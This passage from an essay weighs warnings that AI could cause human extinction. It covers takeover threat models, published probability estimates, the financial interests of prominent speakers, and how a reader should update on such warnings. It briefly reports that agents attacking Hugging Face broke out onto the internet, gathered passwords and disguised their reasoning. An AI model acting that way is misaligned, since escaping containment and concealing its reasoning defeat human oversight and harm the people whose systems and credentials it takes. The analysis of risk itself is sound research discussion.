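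The danger from an AI's waste heat depends heavily on how fast its industry grows. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at humanity's present level, ran on nuclear reactors and doubled its energy use every year, its waste heat after ten years would be more than a tenth of the heat arriving from the Sun, enough to warm the planet by roughly 10 degrees Celsius. People might escape that by retreating to the poles, but they could not escape several more doublings that way. At 2% growth a year, the first ten doublings would take about 350 years.

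An AI that cared slightly about people could keep them alive by slowing its expansion or building them shelters. Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. Shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, so people might survive on a planet that was otherwise dead.

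The delay would matter much more if several AIs were fighting each other. A few days' lead makes almost no difference to how much an AI can eventually build, but it could decide which AI wins. Christiano considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Tarsney's results suggest that a hundred equally strong AIs may be less likely than one dominant AI to seize power from people. If they did seize it, however, they could be more dangerous to live among.

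### Removing possible rivals

Soares also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. The first could find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever. Christiano accepts that a weak AI might reason this way, but argues that a very powerful one could guard against people with less than a trillionth of its resources, so it would gain almost nothing by killing them.

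John Clark Levin (2026) thinks it unlikely that people would passively let an expanding industry kill them. Some would probably resist, which would give the AI more reason to see them as a threat. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

However, the more of a threat people are to an AI, the more it is likely to need them. An AI that had barely won control might have reason to kill many people who opposed it, but it would still need to keep others alive to work. By the time it could manage without human workers, people might no longer be much of a threat.

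### How long an AI would need people

Ajeya Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. It would need machines to do everything people now do to keep AI running. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She also thought AI might take over the world before then, while it still depended on people for physical work.

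The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Robots still have poor hands and need frequent repairs. Six years earlier he had expected delivery robots to be everywhere soon, and they still aren't. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is also known only to its workers. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by the AI that controls them than by their hardware.

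Cotra and Lee agree that an AI could get by with far fewer people before it could get by with none. Lee imagines an AI directing workers who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would still take tens of millions of people, which is also Cotra's guess for how many are needed to sustain today's AI. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI could coerce them or find enough willing helpers, and being useful would no longer protect everyone else.

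An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI understands that it needs them and cares about surviving. AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. It might kill everyone anyway, by mistake or because it didn't mind being destroyed, just as some human killers don't expect to survive.

If misaligned AIs took over, Greenblatt would expect about half of all people to die. He estimates that such a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, which he defines as everyone being dead within 300 years because of the takeover.

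| Cause of extinction after a takeover | Greenblatt's estimate |
|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% |

In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly a quarter of humanity to the average death toll. He calls these notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, but by his estimates the expected share of people killed is about twice the chance of extinction, so the risk of mass death differs greatly from the risk of extinction.

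### Losing control without an attack

In the scenarios discussed so far, an AI takes control against people's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

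AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people one job at a time. Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and much of what they earn comes back to companies as spending. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could neglect its citizens, as some oil-rich states do. Companies and countries that kept people in charge would tend to lose to those that didn't. Welfare payments would keep people fed, but would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

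People might stay comfortable but no longer control what happens, or, in a worse outcome, be unable to afford to live. If a field earns its owner $1,000 a year growing wheat but would earn $3,000 covered in solar panels for a data centre, the owner puts up the panels. As other owners do the same, bread gets more expensive, even though nobody meant any harm. In a fictional story by Critch and Tsimerman, this continues until most of the remaining people starve. Kulveit and colleagues report that Critch has elsewhere put the chance of extinction through such a gradual handover at 50%. That makes him far more pessimistic about this route than Greenblatt is about takeover.

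Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in Kulveit and colleagues' account slide towards catastrophe without fighting back. The account describes how changes in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another, but in Jedlička's view it leaves out the reactions that would slow those changes. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. The public alarm of September 2026 is a small example, since people were demanding limits on AI long before it had taken most of their jobs.

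Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would get harder as AI took over policing and made strikes useless. That is plausible late in the process, but early on people still have their votes and their jobs, so they would have to miss many chances to turn back before the process ended in extinction. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but the alternative may be serious social conflict.

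Gradual disempowerment is separate from the argument about an AI's own goals. People could lose control even if premise 2 were false and every AI did exactly what its owner asked. It also isn't misuse in the usual sense, since nobody has to intend harm. Someone persuaded by Kulveit and colleagues has a reason to worry about extinction that would remain even if the labs solved alignment. The two dangers could also combine, because an AI with unintended goals would have much less to overcome if people had already handed control of their factories and armies to AI.

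### Which outcome the evidence supports

The evidence from 2026 is most relevant to loss of control. The summer's break-ins were failures of the same kind as a permanent loss of control, but far less severe. They provide very little evidence about what an AI would do with people who could no longer stop it.

RAND's work gives some support to the case for mass death, because several of the disasters it studied could kill billions without killing everyone. Mass death could also happen during a failed takeover. The case for extinction depends much more on guesses about what a far more capable AI would want. Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt all take the danger seriously but disagree about those guesses.

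The difference between loss of control and extinction matters most when a warning gives a timeframe. For Jaan Tallinn to be right about extinction within "the next few years", an AI would have to escape human control in that time and then kill everyone, either after becoming able to operate without people or regardless of the consequences for itself. People could permanently lose control sooner, while the AI still depended on millions of them to keep the power on.

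## Weighing the speakers: what they know and what they stand to gain

Almost all the evidence on the five premises comes from researchers, lab records and philosophers, and readers can judge it without knowing what Greg Jensen thinks. His warning adds to that evidence only if he knows things the labs haven't published, or if he stands to lose enough by speaking up to show that he means it.

### Why the warnings come from finance

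Some financiers got to know the labs early. In Bridgewater's *Co-CIO Greg Jensen on AI, Our Outlook, and Optimistic Pricing* (2023), the transcript of an earlier Odd Lots interview, Jensen says he came across OpenAI in 2016 or 2017, met many of its people and invested when it changed from a charity into a company. He also calls himself "literally the first check for Anthropic". Few outsiders have followed both labs for so long. But he already had this access in 2023, when he talked mainly about what AI could do for investors and the economy, so access alone can't explain his alarm in 2026.

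An argument persuaded Jaan Tallinn that AI was dangerous before he put money into AI labs to "displace money that doesn't care". According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, Eliezer Yudkowsky convinced him during four hours in an airport restaurant in March 2009. Fortune (2020) reports instead that investing in the London lab DeepMind first made him fear that AI might destroy humanity, which would suggest he saw something frightening there, but DeepMind didn't exist until 2010.

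He also sees less of what happens inside Anthropic than he used to. Earlier in 2026, he said on the podcast Manifold that individual stakeholders had less and less voice as the company's board grew, and that events there were hard to follow from out of town. He had no direct part in the company's decision to hold back its Mythos model. A headline that calls him an "Anthropic investor" is therefore not evidence that he has seen secret test results.

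Another explanation is that these people make their living from rare, large losses. Paul Tudor Jones became famous for profiting from the 1987 crash, and Michael Burry from the one in 2008. In 2023 Jensen explained that statistics alone don't work well in markets because history has run only once and a debt cycle can take 70 years. Investors like him have to reason about events that are missing from their data, and so does anyone thinking about extinction.

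The same training leads them to warn about disasters they think are unlikely. A trader who makes 100 bets, each with a 1% risk of ruin, has a 63% chance of being ruined, so good traders refuse such bets even though each one will probably turn out fine. When one of them warns about AI, he may mean that a 1% risk is far too high, but listeners may think he means that disaster is likely. The habit also produces false alarms. Burry told his followers to sell in January 2023 and admitted two months later that he had been wrong. The habit doesn't determine which disaster someone will fear, either. Ray Dalio, who founded Jensen's firm, warned about a bubble in Pringle's article.

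Jensen also works with the models. By 2023 he was leading a 17-person AI venture at Bridgewater, which had given the models its own test for investment associates. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude did about as well as a first-year associate, and GPT-4 did significantly better. Someone who gives the same test every year gets a good sense of how fast AI is improving. That helps in judging premise 1, but much less in judging premises 2 and 3, because a model answering questions about bonds has little opportunity to deceive anyone or resist being switched off.

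Outsiders may be freer to talk. In 2023 Tallinn was disappointed that the labs he had funded wouldn't sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Anthropic said its policy was not to sign petitions. Staff have money at stake too. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate said he wouldn't be happy. Yet Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% while working at Anthropic, and before Jensen's interview. By 2026 outsiders were freer mostly in what they asked for. Tallinn wants training to stop, while Dario Amodei opposes a pause.

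The alarm of September 2026 partly explains the timing of these warnings. Jensen spoke within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation post, when journalists were looking for this sort of quotation. But he had already made his case for regulation to clients on 28 July, and Tallinn and Jones had been worried for much longer. The alarm may have moved Jensen from talking about safety risks to extinction, and it got him a bigger audience.

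### What they own

Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, which raised $124 million. The host of Manifold told him that an AI had estimated his stake at about $10 billion, adding that this could be totally wrong, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. Ten days after Anthropic's shares began trading, the Kazakh edition of Forbes ran a profile titled *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). He evidently had a very large stake at the time of the offering. Early shareholders usually can't sell for some months after a company goes public. If that restriction applied to Tallinn, he couldn't have sold his shares before the price reacted to his December warning.

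It is unclear whether Jensen still owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Gestión writes that he "was" one of the first investors in both, and he doesn't appear to have said publicly what he still owns. Bridgewater, a hedge fund, can bet on AI companies' shares falling as well as rising, so an outsider can't tell which outcome would suit Jensen best.

Burry may have a financial interest in raising alarm. His fund disclosed bets against Nvidia in November 2025. When he said he hoped for a crash that would stop what IBTimes UK calls the "Skynet IPO", he may have stood to profit from one. Journalists often ask whether a pessimist owns AI shares, and they should ask as often whether he has bet against them.

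### Whether they profit from the alarm

Galloway finds it "obnoxious and unhelpful" that AI founders have become concerned only after "vesting their way to billionaire status". He was writing about founders, but people could say the same of early investors who call for AI development to slow down after they have made their money.

Financial interest doesn't explain Tallinn's warnings well, because he was worried 12 years before he invested in Anthropic and his demands could hurt the company. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told the BBC "That process needs to stop", referring to AI helping to build more AI. He also said the Trump administration had taken a step in the right direction by stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. Shareholders rarely welcome a government blocking their company's product. Jensen listed regulation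 among the risks to the labs' revenue growth in his July call, so he knew that the rules he favoured could make the labs less valuable.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, is in a similar position. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article from the day of Anthropic's IPO. The Times reported that his early investment in the company was about to be worth billions, and that he had repeatedly posted about his worry that Anthropic and AI were advancing too quickly for society to control.

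None of this is much of a sacrifice. Someone who loses half of $10 billion still has $5 billion, whereas Coxon gave up unvested shares. Tallinn invested to keep out people who cared less about safety, but in 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". If so, that reason for holding the shares is now weaker. He could still put the proceeds to good use, and he has given a lot to safety research, but that is a different justification.

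### Whether alarm advertises the product

According to Dina, the BBC noted that some critics regard stark predictions about AI as product hype. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and customers may notice only the claim about power.

Anthropic has used the theme in its advertising. *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026; roughly, "The two-faced 'doomsday preacher' who runs a trillion-dollar AI empire"), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises an investigation by The Information. In this account, a director proposed a "charm offensive" about cures for cancer and rare diseases, Amodei rejected the idea on the spot, and an Anthropic advertisement during the football World Cup showed a row of gravestones.

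By autumn, the warnings were causing Anthropic trouble. On 14 October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked it to suspend its share offering, citing Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei's own essay. Levine oversees pension funds worth more than $325 billion, with about $7 million invested indirectly in Anthropic. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拿出3208亿，这是为AI灭世论“买单”吗？* (2026) (roughly, "Is Anthropic paying the bill for AI doomsday talk?") reports his letter. It also reports that the technology investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei in August for adding to hostility towards AI and new data centres. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the extinction warning could make the offering fail (Duprey, 2026, *Chamath Palihapitiya*).

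The offering raised more than $80 billion, the most ever, so Palihapitiya was wrong about the damage. But that doesn't show that alarm sells, as the critics claim, because buyers may have looked only at Anthropic's revenue. The share filing is poor evidence for either side. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, mentions its "apocalyptic warnings", and a September draft had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. But companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly so that shareholders can't sue them later for hiding one.

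The accusation that these warnings are hype is weaker against people who don't sell AI models. But Jensen has a stake in Bridgewater's reputation for understanding AI, and a grim prediction on a popular podcast is good publicity for it.

### Whether regulation protects the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The technologist Harper Reed and the investor John Borthwick discuss the danger that safety warnings will be used this way in Hidden Forces' *Will AI Really Kill Us All?*, and the BBC also mentioned critics who think the biggest developers want rules that protect their lead. Safety rules can favor large companies. A safety audit that costs $20 million would take 0.1% of revenue from a lab that brings in $20 billion, but it would close a start-up with $10 million.

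The charge of self-interest has some force against Tallinn's proposed halt, because Anthropic could go on selling Claude while saving the cost of training a successor, and no competitor could overtake it. But investors have priced Anthropic for years of rapid growth, and a halt would remove much of the reason to expect it. The cap Tallinn wanted in 2023 on the computing power used to train a model would hurt a leading lab more, since smaller rivals could keep catching up until they reached the cap. Legal liability for developers, which Jensen wants, would apply to everyone, though a big company can survive a lawsuit that would bankrupt a small one.

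When weighing what the speakers stand to gain, the details of a rule matter more than whether there is one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry limits based partly on pretraining loss. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that a cap on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Kaplan may well be right, but both men work for companies that would gain or lose from the choice of measure. That is a good reason to have people outside the labs write the rules, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, because a company can exploit a real danger.

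### What investors understand about AI

A story Jensen told in 2023 gives a fair idea of his expertise. He said that a "mediocre" Go player had beaten Google's AlphaGo program by slowly drawing a huge circle around its pieces, a trick that no six-year-old would fall for. Something very like this did happen that year, but the program was KataGo, which other developers built with similar methods, and the man who beat it ranked just below the top amateur level. Jensen correctly concluded that a system can play brilliantly without understanding what a child understands, but he got the details wrong. This is about what one should expect from a well-informed user who doesn't build these systems.

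Tallinn is a programmer who has studied the argument for 17 years. On Manifold he declined to describe exactly how AI might escape, because every added detail makes a story less likely. That reasoning is correct, and many people who warn about AI forget it. However, he has not trained a leading model, and he opened by saying that nobody knows how the future will unfold.

The two men are most worth hearing on premise 4. Jensen has spent decades watching companies and governments under pressure, and he knows how hard it is to stop spending while rivals continue. But he and the other financiers mostly pass on what lab researchers have told them about how training might produce unintended goals.

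### Huang, Andreessen and Sacks

People who dismiss the danger have interests too, and what they say usually serves them. Jensen Huang, who has put the risk at "zero percent", runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train AI and would be badly hurt by a worldwide slowdown in AI development. On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, he argued that much of the extra computing power goes into making models reason and check facts before they answer, which makes them safer, and that AI would help defenders as well as attackers. Models do make fewer careless errors when they reason first, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also reasoned at length, and used some of that reasoning to disguise how they had got their answers.

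Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI and in many start-ups that new rules could burden. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay from June 2023, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", since AI is not alive and has no wants. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan makes much the same objection, but it doesn't address the versions of the argument that require only a system directed at the wrong goal. Andreessen's better challenge is to ask the pessimists what observation would prove them wrong. In 2023 they had little to offer in reply. Researchers can now test parts of premises 1 and 2, but nobody can test premise 5.

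David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were bunched together. This was a sensible reading of the evidence then, but it looks weaker after a year in which METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. The New York Times reported the following month that he had kept hundreds of AI-linked investments, and he disputed the article's claims.

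| Speaker | Financial interest | Position | Likely effect on that interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | large early stake in Anthropic | halt the training of new models | lowers its value |
| Jensen | early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic; present holdings unclear | slow down, make developers liable | lowers the labs' value; effect on Bridgewater unknown |
| Burry | bets against Nvidia in 2025 | hopes for a market crash | may raise it |
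| Huang | runs Nvidia and owns a large stake in it | risk is "zero percent" | protects chip sales |
| Andreessen | OpenAI and many AI start-ups | AI won't want to kill anyone | protects the start-ups |
| Sacks | technology investments, many linked to AI | predictions of runaway AI were wrong | protects them |

A statement against the speaker's interest is better evidence that he believes it, but not that it is true. If Huang would deny the danger whether or not it existed, his denial shouldn't make anyone more or less worried.

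### How far a warning should move a reader

A reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a warning should change her mind. Suppose she starts with a 5% probability that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. She then hears a warning from someone who would be twice as likely to give it if the danger were real as if it were not. She doubles the odds to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%.

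Ten such warnings would double the odds ten times, to 1,024 to 19, or a probability of 98%, if the speakers reached their views independently. If all ten are repeating what the same lab researchers told them, they count as one warning, and the probability is still 9.5%. Most cases fall between these two. The speakers may share a source but add some judgement of their own, so that each is, say, 1.1 times as likely to pass the warning on if the danger is real as if it isn't.

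| Ten warnings, starting from 5% | Odds multiplied by | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| All repeat one source | 2 | 9.5% |
| One source, but each speaker adds a little judgement | 5.2 | 21% |
| Three independent sources | 8 | 30% |
| All independent | 1,024 | 98% |

The financiers of 2026 are far from independent. Jones relies on four modellers from the labs. Jensen cited the break-in at Hugging Face, so anyone who has already weighed the records of that attack would count it twice if she raised her estimate because he mentioned it. Tallinn got the argument from Yudkowsky, and Semafor reports that he met Amodei through Yudkowsky's institute. It adds that both men share the outlook of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

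The factor of two is also too high for Tallinn's December interview. He is a long-standing campaigner, so the factor should be close to one. And no warning can change the estimate of someone who starts from Huang's "zero percent", because doubling zero still gives zero.

News reports list only the executives who spoke out, but the silence of the others is also evidence. Imagine 1,000 executives, each with a 2% chance of speaking out if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it isn't. A reader would expect about 20 warnings if the danger is real and 10 if it isn't. Hearing exactly ten should lower her estimate that the danger is real, even though each warning by itself would raise it. Executives keep quiet for many reasons and copy one another, so any real numbers put into this example would be unreliable.

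## Estimating a probability

A reader who hears a warning needs a starting probability, which she can work out from the five premises. She gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the five. The numbers below are illustrations for a sceptical reader and a worried one, and nobody has proposed them as estimates. The last column starts from the sceptic's numbers and raises one premise at a time to the worried reader's figure.

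| Premise | Sceptical reader | Worried reader | Sceptic's result with only this premise raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable enough | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.7% |
| 2. Unintended goals | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| 3. Acts against people | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.5% |
| 4. People fail to stop it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.9% |
| 5. Everyone dies | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.9% |
| All five multiplied | 1.4% | 19% | |

The worried reader's answer is 13 times the sceptic's, although they don't differ greatly on any one premise. The first four premises alone give 4.8% for the sceptic and 32% for the worried reader, which are roughly their probabilities that people lose control to an AI with its own goals.

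Premises 4 and 5 affect the sceptic's estimate most because she gave them the lowest probabilities. If she became certain of premise 1, her estimate would rise from 1.4% to only 1.8%, compared with 4.8% if she became certain of premise 4. Most AI news is about what the newest model can do. That news should change the estimate only a little for someone who already expects very capable AI, unless progress is so fast that it also leaves people less time to respond.

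### Long chains and separate routes

Long chains of premises tend to lower estimates. People are reluctant to answer 99% to any question about the future, so they may give 70% to a step that is nearly certain. Five steps at 70% each multiply to 17%. If somebody splits each step in two and people still answer 70%, the ten steps multiply to 3%, although the argument hasn't changed.

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than 50%.

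The premises about AI are linked in a similar way. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to steer. She would give premises 2, 3 and 4 a probability of 80% each if it is hard, and 10% each if it is easy. The probability that all three are true is then 51% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, which averages to about 26%. Multiplying the premises' average probabilities, 45% each, would give only 9%. That is too low because once she assumes that premise 2 is true, AI is probably hard to steer, so she should raise premise 3 from 45% to 72%, and premise 4 to 79% if premise 3 is true as well.

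Someone who has multiplied five numbers can check the result by answering a shorter question, such as how likely people are to lose control of AI, and seeing whether the two answers roughly agree. For this reason, Carlsmith tried a shorter version of his argument with three premises.

The other standard objection is that a chain covers only one route to disaster, and the probabilities of separate routes have to be added. If the sceptic thinks there is also a 1% chance of extinction through misuse and a 1% chance through a gradual handover to AI, her total comes to about 3.4%. That is the right figure for whether AI will lead to our extinction. To judge Greg Jensen's warning, though, she should leave out those two routes and add only the probabilities of other ways an AI with its own goals could kill everyone. For example, the five premises don't cover the possibility that an AI much too weak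 to overpower humanity might release a deadly virus by mistake.

Listing many routes to extinction can inflate an estimate just as easily as requiring a long chain of steps can shrink one. It is easy to list 20 ways AI could kill everyone, and 1% sounds modest for each. If they are independent, the probability that at least one happens is about 18%.

### Published estimates

Carlsmith published the best-known estimate of this kind in 2021. He gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5% by 2070, and the top of his range was about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. His first premise, at 65%, was that people could build sufficiently capable AI by 2070 at an affordable cost. Most readers would now give that premise a higher probability, but changing it to 95% and leaving the others alone raises the 5% only to 7.5%.

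His figures are for permanent loss of power, so they are too high for extinction. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have a 25% chance of killing everyone. Multiplying by that 25% lowers 5% to a little over 1%, and 10% to 2.5%, though neither man did this calculation.

In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and gave different groups different versions of a question about the risk from AI. One version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between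 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the version, put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more.

The answers weren't entirely consistent. When AI Impacts asked another group about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. A narrower cause can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the answer. These researchers also answered before AI agents could do much. Their expertise is in building AI, which helps them judge premises 1 and 2 more than the rest.

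*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answer of 10% is more a curiosity than a forecast, because the models learned from text in which people discuss this question and probably this survey.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of AI specialists with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting things like elections and wars. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers. Hadshar, who wrote an account of the tournament with the institute, describes four stages of discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000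 as extinction. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI specialists' was 3%. After months of argument, the two groups' forecasts were hardly any closer.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, especially the superforecasters. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores that month.

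The superforecasters underestimated premise 1, which is a good reason to discount their 0.38% somewhat, but it doesn't show that the specialists were right about the other four premises. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, that questions resolving by 2030 will show whether the more accurate forecasters also hold different views about long-term risks.

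The institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the latest round, which included questions on AI's overall effect on society, the arrival of human-level AI and METR's time horizon. The answers should help with premise 1, but the best-known comparison of forecasts about extinction itself is still the one from 2022.

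The highest recent figures come from individuals, and some are much higher than Evan Hubinger's "above 10%". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neither figure came with a calculation that a reader could check.

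| Who and when | Event | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | nearly everyone permanently loses power, by 2070 | six premises multiplied | 5%, then above 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | tournament with discussion | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | tournament with discussion | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | survey | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
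| Irving, 2026 | extinction, no date | personal judgement | about 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | extinction, within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | personal judgement | 70% |

### Why informed people disagree

Estimates vary partly because people are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known estimates that run from below 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Paul Christiano at 46%, a figure from his 2023 post that covers every way people might irreversibly ruin the future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

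The estimate also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people at a Harvard event on the subject an adapted version of the survey question. Before the event, their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably already worried, and the question also asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded".

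But much of the disagreement is real. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed strongly looked for the source of their disagreement. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had changed its estimate much.

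When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, the two groups' estimates were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics also saw a serious risk from AI, but they mostly thought the world changes slowly and people would have a long time to notice problems and fix them. This is close to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology, and it makes the pace of AI research one of the most important facts in the dispute.

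People also start from different assumptions. A sceptic may argue that humanity has survived for some 300,000 years and every prediction of its end has been wrong, so a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence. A worried person may reply that nobody has built anything smarter than people before, so the record is a poor guide to what happens when someone does. They may add that the record could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down. Both starting points are reasonable, and no experiment can show which is right.

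Asking in advance what would change one's mind is more practical. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and 3 superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the interviewees' views about AI risk. Suppose a reader's estimate is 5%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI will escape its lab and survive on outside servers for a month. If that would raise her estimate to 15%, she should lower it to 2.5% if it doesn't happen, because 20% of 15 plus 80% of 2.5 is 5. Someone who would raise her estimate after bad news but never lower it when the news doesn't come is making a mistake.

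One of the best questions the 22 participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their estimates. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed some of these abilities. They broke out onto the internet and gathered passwords, but they didn't set up copies of themselves beyond OpenAI's reach.

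### What interest rates imply

Some economists try to infer investors' beliefs about AI from market prices, because investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect extinction have less reason to save, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) has to rise to attract savings.

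Suppose people will lend $100 for a year if they get back $102 after inflation. Now add a 1% chance that everyone dies during the year. To make the loan equally attractive, the borrower has to promise about $103, because 99% of $103 is $102. A yearly extinction risk of 1% therefore raises the real interest rate by about one percentage point. In the standard model, the rate is roughly the sum of three things:

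- people's ordinary impatience
- the expected growth of consumption, multiplied by a number (often 1 or 2) for how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer
- the yearly risk of extinction

The growth term means that beneficial AI would raise interest rates too, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today and some reason to borrow. We therefore can't tell from a high rate whether investors expect great wealth or disaster, but a low rate suggests that they expect neither soon. When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either powerful AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong about it.

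Real interest rates are no longer low. On 16 November 2026 the real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 2.92%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). A year earlier, an auction of these bonds produced a real yield of 1.843%, according to Enna's *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand* (2025). Multpl's *10 Year Real Interest Rate*, which follows the same series, gives a long-run average of 0.98% and an earlier peak of 2.89% in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

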